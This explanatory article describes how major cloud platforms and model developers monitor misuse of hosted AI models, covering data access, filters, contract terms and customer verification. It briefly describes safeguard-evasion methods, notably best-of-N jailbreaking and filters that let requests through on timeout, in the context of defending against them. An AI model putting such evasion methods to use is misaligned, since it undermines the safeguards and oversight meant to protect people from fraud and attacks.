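# How cloud platforms police misuse of the AI models they host

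## How hosted models are sold and who can see a request

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud are cloud platforms, which rent out computing over the internet. They also sell access to artificial intelligence models, some their own and many from other companies. A bank, for example, can use software to summarise its customers' complaints without owning a model or the expensive chips that run one. It opens a cloud account, sends text to a web address and pays for the answers, usually by the token (a word or part of a word). Models used this way are called hosted models. AWS sells them mainly through Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft through Microsoft Foundry, and Google through its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform.

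People who want to do harm can use the same models. Misuse here means use that breaks a platform's or developer's rules, usually because it would hurt somebody. For example, a fraudster might ask a model for two hundred text messages that look as though a bank sent them. An intruder who has broken into a hospital's network might ask for code to copy its passwords. A student might upload a classmate's photograph to an image model and ask for a nude version. Cloud platforms forbid such uses and run systems meant to catch them. What those systems can catch depends on who can see the request, which varies more than customers might guess from knowing which company bills them.

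### The parties, and the path of one request

The model developer is the company that trained the model, such as Anthropic for Claude, OpenAI for GPT or Google for Gemini. The cloud platform sells access to the model. The customer holds the cloud account, and the end user uses an application the customer has built, often without knowing which model or cloud it runs on. Sometimes a reseller buys access and sells it on. LLM Gateway's *Azure Anthropic Provider*, for instance, lists prices for Claude models that the company reaches through Microsoft Foundry. One company can also fill two roles, as Google does when it hosts Gemini.

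Suppose a travel agency has put a chat assistant on its website. When a traveller types a question, the agency's application receives it first. The agency can read the question, store it or refuse to pass it on, and it probably knows more about the traveller than anyone who handles the request later, such as their login, booking and payment card. The application then adds its own instructions and sends the combined text, called the prompt, to the cloud platform under the agency's credentials, so the request normally carries the agency's identity and not the traveller's. Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, customers such as the agency are responsible for what their end users send as well as for what they send themselves.

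If the agency buys through a reseller, the reseller also handles the text, and the cloud platform sees the reseller's account instead of the agency's. LLM Gateway lists a "safety identifier" as "forwarded" for its Foundry route. This is presumably a label that lets the company upstream tell users apart.

The platform's software first checks the credentials and meters the use. It can reject a request without reading the prompt if the key is invalid or the account has hit its rate limit. A content filter may then score the prompt and block it. Otherwise, the prompt goes to the machines that run the model. The model may refuse to answer. The machines' operator processes the text regardless of what its contracts allow its staff to read. The answer passes back through the filter and the platform to the agency's application, which can also withhold it. Copies may remain in the agency's logs or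 in a store that the operator keeps for later checks.

Most of these steps look alike from one service to the next. The large difference lies in who operates the machines in the middle.

### Models that the platform runs

Microsoft calls the models it hosts and sells itself, including OpenAI's, Azure Direct Models. On its data-privacy page for these models (latest listed change in October 2025), Microsoft says that prompts and answers are not available to OpenAI or the other developers, and that the hosted models do not interact with the developers' own services. So if the fraudster uses GPT through Azure, OpenAI does not see the messages. Microsoft's software scans for signs of abuse, and authorized Microsoft employees may read prompts that the software flags or that form part of a suspicious pattern.

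Microsoft also hosts models for outside companies that set their own prices and licence terms. Some of these run as "serverless" deployments, in which the customer does not manage any machines. For these, Microsoft makes the same promise in *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* that it processes the prompts but does not share them with the model's developer. It may, however, give the developer the customer's contact details and volume of use.

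Google both develops Gemini and hosts it on Google Cloud, so there is no outside developer to keep from seeing requests. According to Google Cloud's November 2026 description of its procedure, automated classifiers (programs that score text for a type of harm) look for violations, Google may log prompts when the classifiers find something suspicious, and authorized employees may then assess what was flagged.

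Amazon uses the separation of model developers from customers as a selling point for Bedrock. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, AWS deploys each developer's models in a dedicated "model deployment account" that the developer cannot access. Prompts and answers travel to and from that account without leaving AWS's network. AWS's *Security* documentation for a related product adds that developers cannot see Bedrock's service logs. Under this design, Anthropic, for example, cannot see what Bedrock customers do with its models.

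That design gained an exception in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic classes both as Covered Models, meaning that their capabilities bring extra data-retention and safety terms on every platform. *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (InfoQ, 2026) reported that Bedrock customers could use them only by switching on a setting named `provider_data_share`, which sent prompts and outputs to Anthropic for retention and human review. The security firm Securosis objected that neutrality had been the whole point of Bedrock and that "the broker is now a passthrough." It also noticed that AWS warned the data would leave its security boundary, while Anthropic wrote in a support article that the retained data stayed in AWS.

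As of November 2026, AWS's *Data retention* describes a newer setting, `aws_review`, under which AWS keeps the prompts and its own staff may read them. Neither this setting nor the older one, which still exists, now shares anything with the developer. A customer who declines review ordinarily cannot use Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2. AWS describes the review as a condition that some developers attach to their models. Anthropic requires that somebody be able to read the traffic, and AWS fills that role. The older AWS assurance that no human has access to Bedrock inputs and outputs therefore does not hold for these models.

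### Models that the developer runs

In Microsoft Foundry, by contrast, Anthropic runs Claude, although the customer finds it in the same catalogue as GPT, can sign in with the same Microsoft credentials and pays on the same Azure bill. When Microsoft announced the service's general availability, it said that Anthropic "operates the inference and is the data processor". Inference means running the model to produce an answer, and a data processor, in data-protection law, is the company that handles data on the customer's behalf.

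The customer chooses between two hosting options. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* defines "Hosted on Azure" as a service that Anthropic operates on Azure infrastructure, and "Hosted on Anthropic" as a service that Anthropic operates on its own infrastructure. The choice affects where the service runs, but not who operates it or polices misuse. Under "Hosted on Azure", Anthropic stores retained prompts and answers on Azure infrastructure, including content that its safety systems have flagged for Anthropic to review. Classifier scores, identifiers and billing data go to Anthropic's own systems outside Azure. Some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models are available as "Hosted on Azure", but every version of Fable and Mythos is available only as "Hosted on Anthropic".

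Some customers care a good deal about this. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* quoted a practitioner whose client, a large Dutch bank, does not allow Anthropic's models through Foundry because of how the data is handled, and an engineer who finds OpenAI's models on Azure much easier to get approved. The arrangement also awkwardly divides the information useful for policing misuse between the two companies. Microsoft has the customer's account and invoices, but it says its abuse monitoring covers Azure Direct Models, which do not include Claude. It lists Anthropic's models among the "Non-Microsoft Products" that it has not evaluated. Anthropic monitors what customers do with Claude, but those customers buy access through Microsoft.

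AWS sells a similar service alongside Bedrock. When it announced Claude Platform on AWS in May, AWS (2026) stated that Anthropic operates the service and that customer data is processed outside the AWS security boundary. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, AWS runs the system and processes the data on Bedrock, whereas Anthropic does both on Claude Platform, and AWS supplies sign-in, access control and billing. Here too, the location of the machines is a poor guide to who operates the service. Anthropic still operates Claude Platform for workspaces that customers have created since September 18, 2026, even though the models for those workspaces run on AWS infrastructure.

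### Models that the customer runs

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, and cloud platforms rent out the hardware. On Azure, Microsoft calls one version of this "managed compute". Foundry copies the weights onto virtual machines reserved for the customer, who manages them and pays for processor time instead of tokens. Through managed compute, Microsoft offers hundreds of models from Hugging Face, which distributes openly released models. Microsoft's filtering service can be used with them, but the customer has to connect it and pay for it separately. A customer can also download the weights and run them anywhere, and Microsoft then holds the customer responsible for how the data is processed.

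The travel agency's request would now go from its application to its own rented machine and back. The agency could read all of this traffic and block any of it. The cloud platform would still know who rents the machine and for how long, but it would not routinely see the prompts. Stolen or resold access to a hosted model does not hide prompts from the platform in the same way.

### One model, several watchers

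Each service has its own operator, so the company that monitors a given model depends on which service the customer uses. Claude Fable 5 is the clearest example. The table shows the ordinary terms as of November 2026, excluding customers with special exemptions.

| Route to Claude Fable 5 | Who operates the service | Who may review flagged prompts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS |
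| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Google Cloud | Google | Google, with automated analysis by Google and the developer | Google Cloud |

A customer with a single AWS account can therefore send the same prompt to the same model by two routes. AWS monitors one, and Anthropic monitors the other.

The Google row is the least certain. Google Cloud tells customers that they must enable sharing of Fable 5 data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, while Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the retained data stays in Google's cloud. In June, Securosis suggested that two similar statements about Bedrock could both be true if the data stays in the platform's storage and Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers read it there. Google Cloud may work the same way, but neither company says so explicitly.

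Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that the company's policies "follow the model" onto every cloud, and that its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems apply to all traffic, even where a customer has permission to store nothing. But AWS states that no customer content on Bedrock reaches Anthropic. A classifier that runs next to the model inside AWS would be consistent with both statements, though it is harder to see how Anthropic could act against a particular customer without AWS's help.

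Who can see requests to OpenAI's models also depends on the platform. On Azure, Microsoft monitors the models and OpenAI sees nothing. On Bedrock, AWS keeps traffic that a classifier has flagged, analyses it automatically and does not share it with OpenAI. On Google Cloud, Google logs the prompts, but OpenAI decides which customers can get an exemption, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*.

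This division has a drawback that none of the companies discusses at length. If an extortion group spreads its work over Bedrock, Foundry and Google Cloud, whoever monitors each platform sees only part of it unless they share information. But a platform that hosts many developers' models can notice one customer misusing several of them, which no single developer could do.

### Refusals, content filters and abuse monitoring

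Three kinds of safeguard stand between a harmful request and a useful answer, and they fail in different ways.

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and a model keeps this training on every cloud that hosts it. Nobody has to read a request for the model to refuse it. But the model can judge a request only from the conversation, and a scammer could ask for the same polite message as an honest bank that wants its customers to confirm a payment. A user who is refused can also reword the request and try again immediately.

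A content filter is a separate program that checks the prompt, the answer or both in real time. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes one that rates text and images for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on four levels of severity. The service returns an error if a prompt exceeds the severity limit and cuts off an answer that does. If it sends the answer in pieces, the earlier ones will already have arrived. If the filter fails or takes too long, the request goes through unfiltered.

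Optional checks cover attempts to trick the model, among other things, but the overview has no category for fraud or for breaking into computers. Of the three examples at the start, only the nude image falls plainly within its main categories. Customers can also switch the filter off for some of the other companies' models that Microsoft hosts. That makes sense if the filter is meant to protect an honest business from its own users, but the filter does little against a dishonest customer.

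Abuse monitoring looks at an account's use over time. Two hundred payment reminders in the names of a dozen banks, from an account that belongs to a recipe website, suggest misuse in a way that a single reminder does not. Anthropic gives the fullest public argument for such monitoring in its explanation of why it insists on keeping Covered Model prompts. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will slip through. Each attempt looks minor, and the pattern is obvious only to someone who can compare them. Anthropic makes the same argument about espionage and data extortion, which an attacker can break into many harmless-looking tasks. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but Anthropic offers it to defend a policy that some customers dislike, and does not report there how many such campaigns the method has caught.

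Platform enforcement could add context and consequences here that refusals and filters cannot. The platform can compare a prompt with the rest of the account's traffic and with what it knows about the account holder. Both AWS and Google Cloud may also ask a customer to explain flagged use and may suspend the account, whereas a refusal or an error message delays the fraudster by a few seconds. But monitoring that works on stored prompts runs after the model has answered, so the intruder in the hospital's network may have the code before anyone at the platform reviews the prompt.

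## The rules customers agree to

A platform needs a contract that forbids fraud before it can suspend a fraudster's account. Customers accept such a contract when they open a cloud account, and often accept more terms when they start using a particular model. A general acceptable use policy covers everything the platform sells, including plain storage. A second policy covers AI services, and for many models the developer adds a third. Platforms often include these additional policies "by reference", which means the main contract links to a named document, and its text binds the customer as if it were printed in the contract.

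### From the cloud contract to the developer's policy

The May 11, 2026 version of AWS's Service Terms made anyone who uses its AI services responsible for complying with its Responsible AI Policy (AWS, 2026), which AWS last updated in January 2025 (AWS, 2025). This policy supplements AWS's general Acceptable Use Policy and covers other companies' models as well as Amazon's own. According to *Bedrock third-party model terms apply*, a record from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, the October 1, 2026 version of AWS's terms also has customers who use another company's model agree to "the applicable terms here", with a link.

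AWS collects the developers' terms in *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. For Claude, the document reproduces a contract with Anthropic dated August 18, 2025. Anthropic is the seller under that contract, although AWS runs the model. The contract incorporates Anthropic's Usage Policy, its policy on supported countries and its service-specific terms. So if the travel agency with the chat assistant uses Claude on Bedrock, it has agreed to a policy that AWS did not write and does not reproduce in the document.

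Microsoft includes a short acceptable use policy in its Product Terms. In the August 2026 copy, Microsoft also requires customers of its AI services to follow a separate Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct. Version 2.0 of that code, which Microsoft published in April 2025, has 21 restrictions on use, followed by a long list of forbidden content. Models can also come with their developers' own terms.

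In June 2026, Microsoft extended the code to models that it hosts or lists but classes as "Non-Microsoft Products" (Microsoft, *Summary of Changes*, 2026). These include Claude in Foundry, so Microsoft's rules now cover traffic that it leaves Anthropic to monitor.

Google's general rules are in the Google Cloud Acceptable Use Policy. Google Cloud (2025) issued a version on October 13, 2025, and has since replaced it. Google's rules for AI are in its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), dated December 17, 2024, which also applies to its consumer products. Customers who use Claude on Google Cloud also accept Anthropic's commercial terms.

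### An extra contract for advanced models

Google Cloud adds another document, the *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* dated May 27, 2026, for the strongest models from outside developers. In it, the customer instructs Google to store prompts and answers for a limited time and check them for breaches of the rules that already apply. The Addendum contains no new list of forbidden uses. As of November 2026, it covers every version of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. It covers newer Claude Opus and Sonnet models only when a customer uses them in Anthropic's programme for vetted cybersecurity work.

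Google Cloud customers divide their work into projects, and someone must accept the Addendum once in each project before that project can use an advanced model. According to Google Cloud, that person needs a permission that comes with the administrator role for the AI platform. The administrator opens the model catalogue in the web console and confirms that they act for their organisation and have authority to bind it.

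Google's software can check whether a user has permission to accept the terms, but presumably not whether the user has authority to bind the company. An engineer who administers one project could therefore commit a company to terms that its lawyers have never seen. Google tells companies they can prevent this by withholding the permission or disabling the models. Because consent applies to each project separately, a cautious company can also confine advanced models to one project and keep sensitive work elsewhere.

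Once a customer accepts the Addendum, it lasts as long as the project, even if the customer stops using advanced models. It overrides conflicting terms on those models in the main agreement. Google promises 30 days' notice before it brings a generally available feature under the Addendum. Resellers must put equivalent duties into their own customers' contracts and give Google the right to enforce them, because Google may otherwise have no contract with the company that sends the prompts.

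### What the platforms forbid

The table compares AWS's AI policy with the AI and general policies of the other two companies.

| Subject | AWS: Responsible AI Policy, January 2025 | Microsoft: Code of Conduct, April 2025, and Acceptable Use Policy, August 2026 copy | Google: Prohibited Use Policy, December 2024, and Acceptable Use Policy, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No separate item | No support for "unlawful active attacks or malware campaigns"; no unauthorized access | No "spam, phishing, or malware"; no disruption of others' services |
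| Weapons | No "lethal function in a weapon" without human authorization or control | No item by name; general ban on harm | No item by name; no instructions for making or getting illegal or regulated goods |
| Sexual content | No "non-consensual sexual imagery"; no sexual exploitation of children | No sexually explicit content at all; no erotic or romantic chatbots | No pornography; no non-consensual intimate imagery; no sexual exploitation of children |
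| Surveillance | No "unlawful tracking, monitoring, and identification" | No unlawful surveillance; no persistent tracking without "valid consent" | No tracking or monitoring of people "without their consent" |
| Deception | No "intentional disinformation or deception" | No harmful manipulation through deception; no impersonation without consent | No "frauds, scams, or other deceptive actions" |
| Evading safeguards | No intentional circumvention of "safety filters" | No evading of "restrictions in Metaprompts", the standing instructions given to a model | No circumvention of "abuse protections or safety filters" |

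The AWS AI policy does not list cyberattacks, but AWS customers still may not break into computers, because the general policy also applies. None of the three AI policies mentions biological or chemical weapons. Google's comes closest, with its ban on instructions for synthesizing illegal substances. The AWS item on weapons is about those that kill without a human in control.

Some of the differences would determine whether a business can operate. Microsoft's code prohibits companies from selling an erotic chatbot for adults that runs on any Foundry model. AWS's AI policy has no such ban, though the developer of the chosen model may have one. On surveillance, AWS requires the tracking to be lawful, while Google requires the person's consent. If a government legalised tracking dissidents without their consent, the tracking would meet AWS's requirement but not Google's.

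### When an end user breaks the rules

A scammer who uses somebody else's chatbot usually has no agreement with the cloud platform, so the platform holds its customer responsible for how others use the application. AWS forbids customers to "facilitate or allow others to use" its AI services for a banned purpose. Under Google's October 2025 policy, customers agree not to allow "third parties or Your End Users" to break the rules. A customer could argue that it did not "allow" something it didn't know about.

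Microsoft leaves less room for that argument. It applies its acceptable use policy directly to "those that access an Online Service through Customer". The November 2026 Azure terms also make customers responsible for ensuring that people who use their applications comply. Microsoft's code requires customers to have measures to detect fraudulent users, both when accounts are created and later, and strong technical controls on the model's inputs and outputs. Customers must also test their applications continuously and give users a way to report abuse.

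Anthropic's contract for Bedrock makes the customer responsible for all activity under its account. If an outsider sues Anthropic over what the customer's users typed or over a breach of the Usage Policy, the customer must ordinarily defend the case and pay any judgment. The contract caps most liability at the past 12 months' fees, but the cap does not apply to this obligation. For a small travel agency, such a lawsuit could be a much bigger threat than losing its chatbot.

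Suppose a visitor to the agency's website finds that its assistant will write about anything and has it draft two hundred texts that seem to come from a bank.

If the assistant runs on Claude through Bedrock, the texts fall under AWS's ban on deception. Only the agency has a contract with AWS, so only the agency can breach it, and whether the agency "allowed" the texts is debatable. Anthropic's terms are clearer because they require both the customer "and its Users" to comply with the Usage Policy. AWS may act against the agency, and in an August 2026 copy of its documentation, AWS says its automated detection may look for breaches of developers' policies as well as its own. Anthropic also has a contractual right to suspend the agency, but somebody would first have to tell Anthropic about the texts.

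With GPT on Azure, Microsoft's ban on harmful deception, which extends to "bulk communications, posts, or messages", fits the visitor's conduct almost exactly. The agency is responsible for that conduct. If it took no steps to detect fraudulent users, it has also broken a rule about its own conduct, whether or not a scammer ever used its service. Microsoft may restrict the agency's access. If the agency had chosen Claude in Foundry, Microsoft's code would still apply, but Anthropic would be the company likely to notice the misuse.

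If the agency uses Gemini on Google Cloud, the texts break Google's explicit ban on scams and its general ban on phishing. As before, the agency is the party in breach if it allowed them, and Google may suspend it. If the agency had used Claude Fable 5, it would also have accepted the Addendum and Anthropic's terms.

None of these contracts gives the platform direct control over the visitor. The platform can cut off the agency, but then every honest traveller loses the assistant and the scammer can look for another website. The agency can more easily block one person. Much of the protection therefore depends on whether the threat of losing access makes customers monitor their own users.

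### Broad wording, and the case for it

Read literally, some of these rules forbid ordinary work. Microsoft bans content that "describes" graphic violence, so a newspaper that uses GPT on Azure to summarise war reports would break the rules. It also bans content that "depicts an act of terrorism", a rule that a publisher using the model to prepare a history textbook could easily break. Its ban on use "in any manner that can inflict harm on individuals, organizations, or society" could cover a legal debt-collection letter. Microsoft presumably doesn't want to suspend newspapers, so the rule in practice is whatever its reviewers choose to enforce, and customers can't learn that from the contract.

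Platforms still have good reason to write their rules in general terms. People can work around a precise list. A ban on phishing emails, for example, would not cover text messages. A rule based only on wording would miss a scam that reads like an honest message. If a platform published the exact number of suspicious prompts that triggers a review, fraudsters would know how many they could send without triggering one.

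Specific rules can also need updating for new products that a general ban on harm would already cover. Microsoft published the first version of its unified code on February 26, 2025, and by April 1 had added a section on AI systems that act autonomously.

Broad wording mainly hurts honest customers whose work resembles prohibited uses. Some companies send fake phishing messages to an employer's staff, with the employer's permission, to train them to spot real ones. These companies cannot tell from AWS's word "deception" whether their business is allowed. Published examples of borderline cases would help them without helping real fraudsters much.

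### Exceptions for researchers and governments

Security researchers have a similar difficulty, because testing a chatbot's safeguards means trying to defeat them. AWS's AI policy forbids intentionally circumventing safeguards and has no exception for testing. Microsoft has a fairly narrow exception. Customers may produce otherwise forbidden content to build or evaluate their own safety systems, or to test Microsoft's generative AI services under its penetration-testing rules. They may use the harmful results only for internal evaluation and reporting.

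Google says it may make exceptions to its policy on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds, or where "substantial benefits to the public" outweigh the harm. A researcher could plausibly qualify, but Google does not explain in the policy how to request an exception or who decides. Separate access programmes for vetted researchers partly fill this gap.

Microsoft's code generally forbids customers to infer sensitive attributes such as race or religion, but exempts lawful use by police, governments and courts subject to judicial oversight. It also bars state and local police departments in the United States from using the services for facial recognition. That ban does not mention federal agencies, but the code's other limits on surveillance still apply to them.

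AWS's AI policy has no exception for governments and may have little need for one, because it bans surveillance only when it is unlawful and weapons only when they kill without human authorization or control. A military customer that keeps a person in charge of each strike would not break the weapons rule.

### Changes by link

Incorporation by reference also makes the rules easy to change. In January 2026, Microsoft wrote the terms of several outside developers, including Meta and Mistral, into its Product Terms. In June it replaced them with a link to a documentation page. According to *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), by the licensing consultancy SAMexpert, Microsoft can now change those terms between updates without an entry in its monthly change log. Anthropic's contract for Bedrock lets the company post new terms that ordinarily take effect 30 days later.

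AWS's Service Terms also change often. By September 2, ConductAtlas (2026) had counted 13 material changes in 115 days of monitoring. That figure overstates the burden on AI customers, because the document covers every AWS service, and one of July's changes concerned software for vehicle data. But some changes did matter. ConductAtlas's comparisons show that AWS added a clause on sending Bedrock content to Anthropic in the June 9 version and had removed it by the September 1 version, so a customer who read the terms only in May and October would have missed it.

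The lists of forbidden uses have changed less. AWS's January 2025 AI policy was still current in July 2026, and Google's December 2024 policy was still current in September 2026. A customer that checks only those lists would miss most of what changed during the year.

### Discretion to act, and to ask

Microsoft's code of conduct lets it withdraw access at its "sole discretion" from customers it judges to have broken the rules. Its Product Terms set a higher bar for limiting access, requiring a "reasonable basis to believe" that a violation has occurred. Neither document commits Microsoft to act, and AWS and Google likewise say only that they may investigate or suspend. Nothing in these policies obliges a platform to act on a complaint from a bank whose customers received the scam texts.

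The contracts let platforms question customers about their use of AI. AWS customers must explain their intended uses of AI services on request, and AWS can make reasonable requests for material that shows compliance, including copies of their applications. Anthropic can ask Bedrock customers to help verify their identity and how they use Claude. These powers are probably more useful against dishonest customers than another prohibition would be, because a fraudster can accept any list of forbidden uses with a click but needs a convincing story when asked what the account is for.

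## Checking who the customer is

A platform needs to know who its customers are so that it can contact them with questions and recognise banned customers who return. Customer verification, also called know-your-customer or KYC, means checking who a customer is and what they intend to do. Most hosted models require little more than a payment card. For the riskiest uses, such as testing attacks on a power grid, Anthropic and the US government jointly review the applicant.

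### A payment card, and sometimes a form

Opening a cloud account generally takes an email address, a phone number and a payment card, and most models require nothing more. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025) announced that customers no longer had to activate each model by hand. Microsoft told customers in June 2026 that they did not have to register for most of the models it sells.

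Software makes the decision at this stage. According to the July 2026 copy of AWS's *Request access to models*, a new customer's requests to a model made by another company may succeed while AWS sets up the subscription, which takes up to 15 minutes. After that, requests fail if, for example, the account has no valid payment method.

A working payment card shows that a bank once accepted someone as a customer, but the person using the card may not be that customer. A thief who takes over an honest customer's account benefits from every check the customer passed. Someone who signs up under a false name risks losing the account, but can try again with another card.

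Anthropic's models are an exception on Bedrock. A first-time customer must give a company name, a website, an industry, a description of the intended use and whether the users will be inside or outside the company. A student or lone developer can link to a personal project instead of a company website. AWS grants access as soon as the customer submits the form, before anyone could have read the description. A fraudster could fill in the form with a real travel agency's name and website. GovCloud, the separate set of regions AWS runs for US government work, is the only place where AWS says it grants or denies access based on the answers.

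Customers can also legitimately skip the form by sending requests to a second web address, `bedrock-mantle`, where AWS does not require it. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* lists Claude Fable 5.1, but not Fable 5.2, as open to customers there.

A false answer on the form has no immediate consequence, but it may matter later. If a customer registers an account for a recipe website and then uses it to write payment reminders for a dozen banks, the description is evidence that the customer lied, and makes it harder for them to claim an honest mistake.

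### Microsoft's Limited Access

Microsoft checks far fewer of its customers than it used to. Its 2024 policy, *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service*, required customers to register to use any part of the service and allowed them to use it only for purposes they had selected on the form. By June 2026, Microsoft required registration only for customers who wanted to use a model it had designated as Limited Access or to change the safeguards. Any customer may adjust how severe content must be before the filter blocks it, but customers need approval to turn the filter partly or fully off or to change the abuse monitoring.

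According to the July 2025 copy of Microsoft's guidance on Limited Access, customers choose an intended use from a list and must apply from an organisation's email address, as Microsoft refuses forms sent from personal ones. An answer usually takes five to ten business days. Only "managed" customers, those who already work with a Microsoft account team, are eligible, and a customer cannot ask to become one. Much of the checking therefore happens before anybody fills in a form, as the account team presumably knows the customer's business and has met some of its staff. A managed customer that lies about its purpose risks its whole relationship with Microsoft, which may include its email and file storage as well as its models.

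Limited Access can be brief. Microsoft began offering OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra through the programme on September 3, 2026. By September 14, every Foundry customer could use it, according to Microsoft's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Eleven days of use by known customers may be enough to find faults in a new service, but an attacker can wait until the model is open to all customers.

Approval to change the safeguards has longer-lasting effects. A customer that qualifies can get weaker filters or an exemption from human review, so Microsoft relies more on its initial check of the customer and less on monitoring. This is reasonable for a hospital with confidential records, but it makes a mistake in the initial check more serious because fewer later checks remain to catch it.

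### Anthropic's programme for security work

Companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks and report what they find. The testers' prompts can look exactly like an attacker's, so safeguards that block one will often block the other. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as revised on October 6, 2026, has three tiers and relaxes some of Claude's safeguards for applicants who can show who they are and why they need the change.

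| Tier | Work it covers | Who may apply | What they provide besides proof of identity | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | A description of the work; organisations also attest to basic account security | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Evidence of real security work; attested background checks and controlled devices | Two weeks, recently longer |
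| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as interbank transfers | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authority to test such systems; an account of what Red Team Access does not allow | None |

An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, Anthropic wants evidence it can check independently, and a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. An established testing firm needs only one strong piece of evidence, such as recent credit in the public CVE catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services, employ two certified testers and produce a recent report, contract or client reference.

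Google Cloud still listed the programme as unsupported in August 2026, but its customers can now apply. A customer links its cloud project to an Anthropic account, running a command to prove that it administers the project, and applies through Anthropic's portal. Anthropic decides whether to approve the application, although Google supplies the service and the customer may never have bought anything from Anthropic. The customer then turns on its tier, accepts Google's Advanced AI Safety Addendum and enables data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location it uses.

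On Bedrock, Anthropic limits the programme to organisations that have an exemption from data retention. It says this is because Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated safety flags. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the AWS setting, described earlier, that lets AWS staff read prompts.

A refused applicant keeps the ordinary models and can reapply after seven days. An applicant that gets approved by lying takes a greater risk, because it has linked somebody's face or a company's registration number to whatever it does next. Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Even after approval, extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data remain forbidden in every tier.

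### Models by invitation

When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, most companies could not apply for access. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the model went to launch partners such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Open-source maintainers could apply through a separate programme. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) says account teams will contact customers on the allow-list. OpenAI was similarly strict with a later preview. It contacted selected organisations directly and kept no waiting list, according to *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna*.

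When access is by invitation only, strangers can't get it by lying on an application form. The developer starts with organisations it already knows, which have a great deal to lose if an employee misuses the model. But few organisations can get access this way, and a small company that maintains a hospital's software may need to find flaws in that software as badly as a bank needs to find them in its own.

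Anthropic has since loosened the arrangement. In October it added newer Mythos models to all three tiers of its Cyber Verification Program and moved the Glasswing partners to Specialized Access. An independent researcher with a passport can now apply for Defense Access to a successor to the model that a few dozen organisations had in April, though with safeguards set for defensive work. Anthropic says access to Mythos on the cloud platforms starts about five business days after approval. As of November 2026, it still described the Mythos models as limited to approved partners, though these now include many more kinds of customer.

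### Countries, owners and resellers

Some restrictions depend on where a customer is and who owns it, regardless of what it intends to do. Anthropic offers its models only in countries on a published list. In September 2025 it extended the restriction to companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions such as China. Without the ownership rule, a Chinese group could buy access through a subsidiary in Singapore.

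A platform can guess a customer's country from the billing address, the bank that issued the card and the internet address of the requests. These can mislead, because a company can rent an office abroad or route its traffic through another country. Ownership is harder to determine, because nothing in a request reveals it. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software firm in Dublin. Multiplying the stakes gives the Chinese company 36% of the Dublin firm, which is below the threshold. But if the platform traces control down the chain, the Chinese company controls the Dublin firm, because each company owns a majority of the next. The platform therefore needs to know who owns each company in the chain and which method to use.

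The Bedrock form has no field for a parent company or shareholders. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* does not list ownership among the information an organisation must have ready. A checker can look the company up by its registration number, but many official registers don't show who ultimately owns it. AWS and Anthropic may buy ownership data from specialist firms. Otherwise, they depend largely on the customer to disqualify itself.

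Subsidiaries are another problem, and AWS and Anthropic handle them differently. AWS says that on Bedrock, one form sent from a group's main account covers the group's other accounts. A foreign subsidiary can therefore start using Claude based on an answer that headquarters gave about a different product. Anthropic requires each Claude organisation to apply separately to its Cyber Verification Program.

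To apply such rules to a reseller's customers, the platform would need to know which company is behind each request. In its programme, Anthropic addresses this by letting customers of some platforms built on Claude apply to it directly for verification. It also requires security firms that serve clients to get separate approval, and does not yet offer that approval for products that let those clients prompt the model.

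Enforcing rules about nationality would require further checks. Anthropic accepts a driving licence as proof of identity, but a licence usually does not establish citizenship. Bedrock's ordinary form has a question about whether users will be inside or outside the company, but none about their nationality. This became a practical problem in June 2026, when, according to the *Claude Mythos API Access Guide 2026*, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers to comply with a US directive covering foreign nationals.

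### Cloud companies as regulatory checkpoints

Companies make most of these checks voluntarily. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments should require some of them by law. It notes that training and running the most advanced models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which few companies own. A government could therefore ask the companies that rent out the chips who is building such models and whether those developers follow the rules.

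Heim and colleagues propose four roles for "compute providers". Providers would secure their infrastructure, for example against theft of a model's weights. They would keep records of how much computing each customer uses, so that investigators could link an incident to a company. They would verify customers' identities and some facts about their work, such as whether they are training a model or running one. And they would enforce the rules by refusing computing power to a developer that lacks a required licence. Heim and colleagues point to airlines, which already check passengers' identities, keep records and deny boarding, and to banks, which must do much the same to prevent money laundering.

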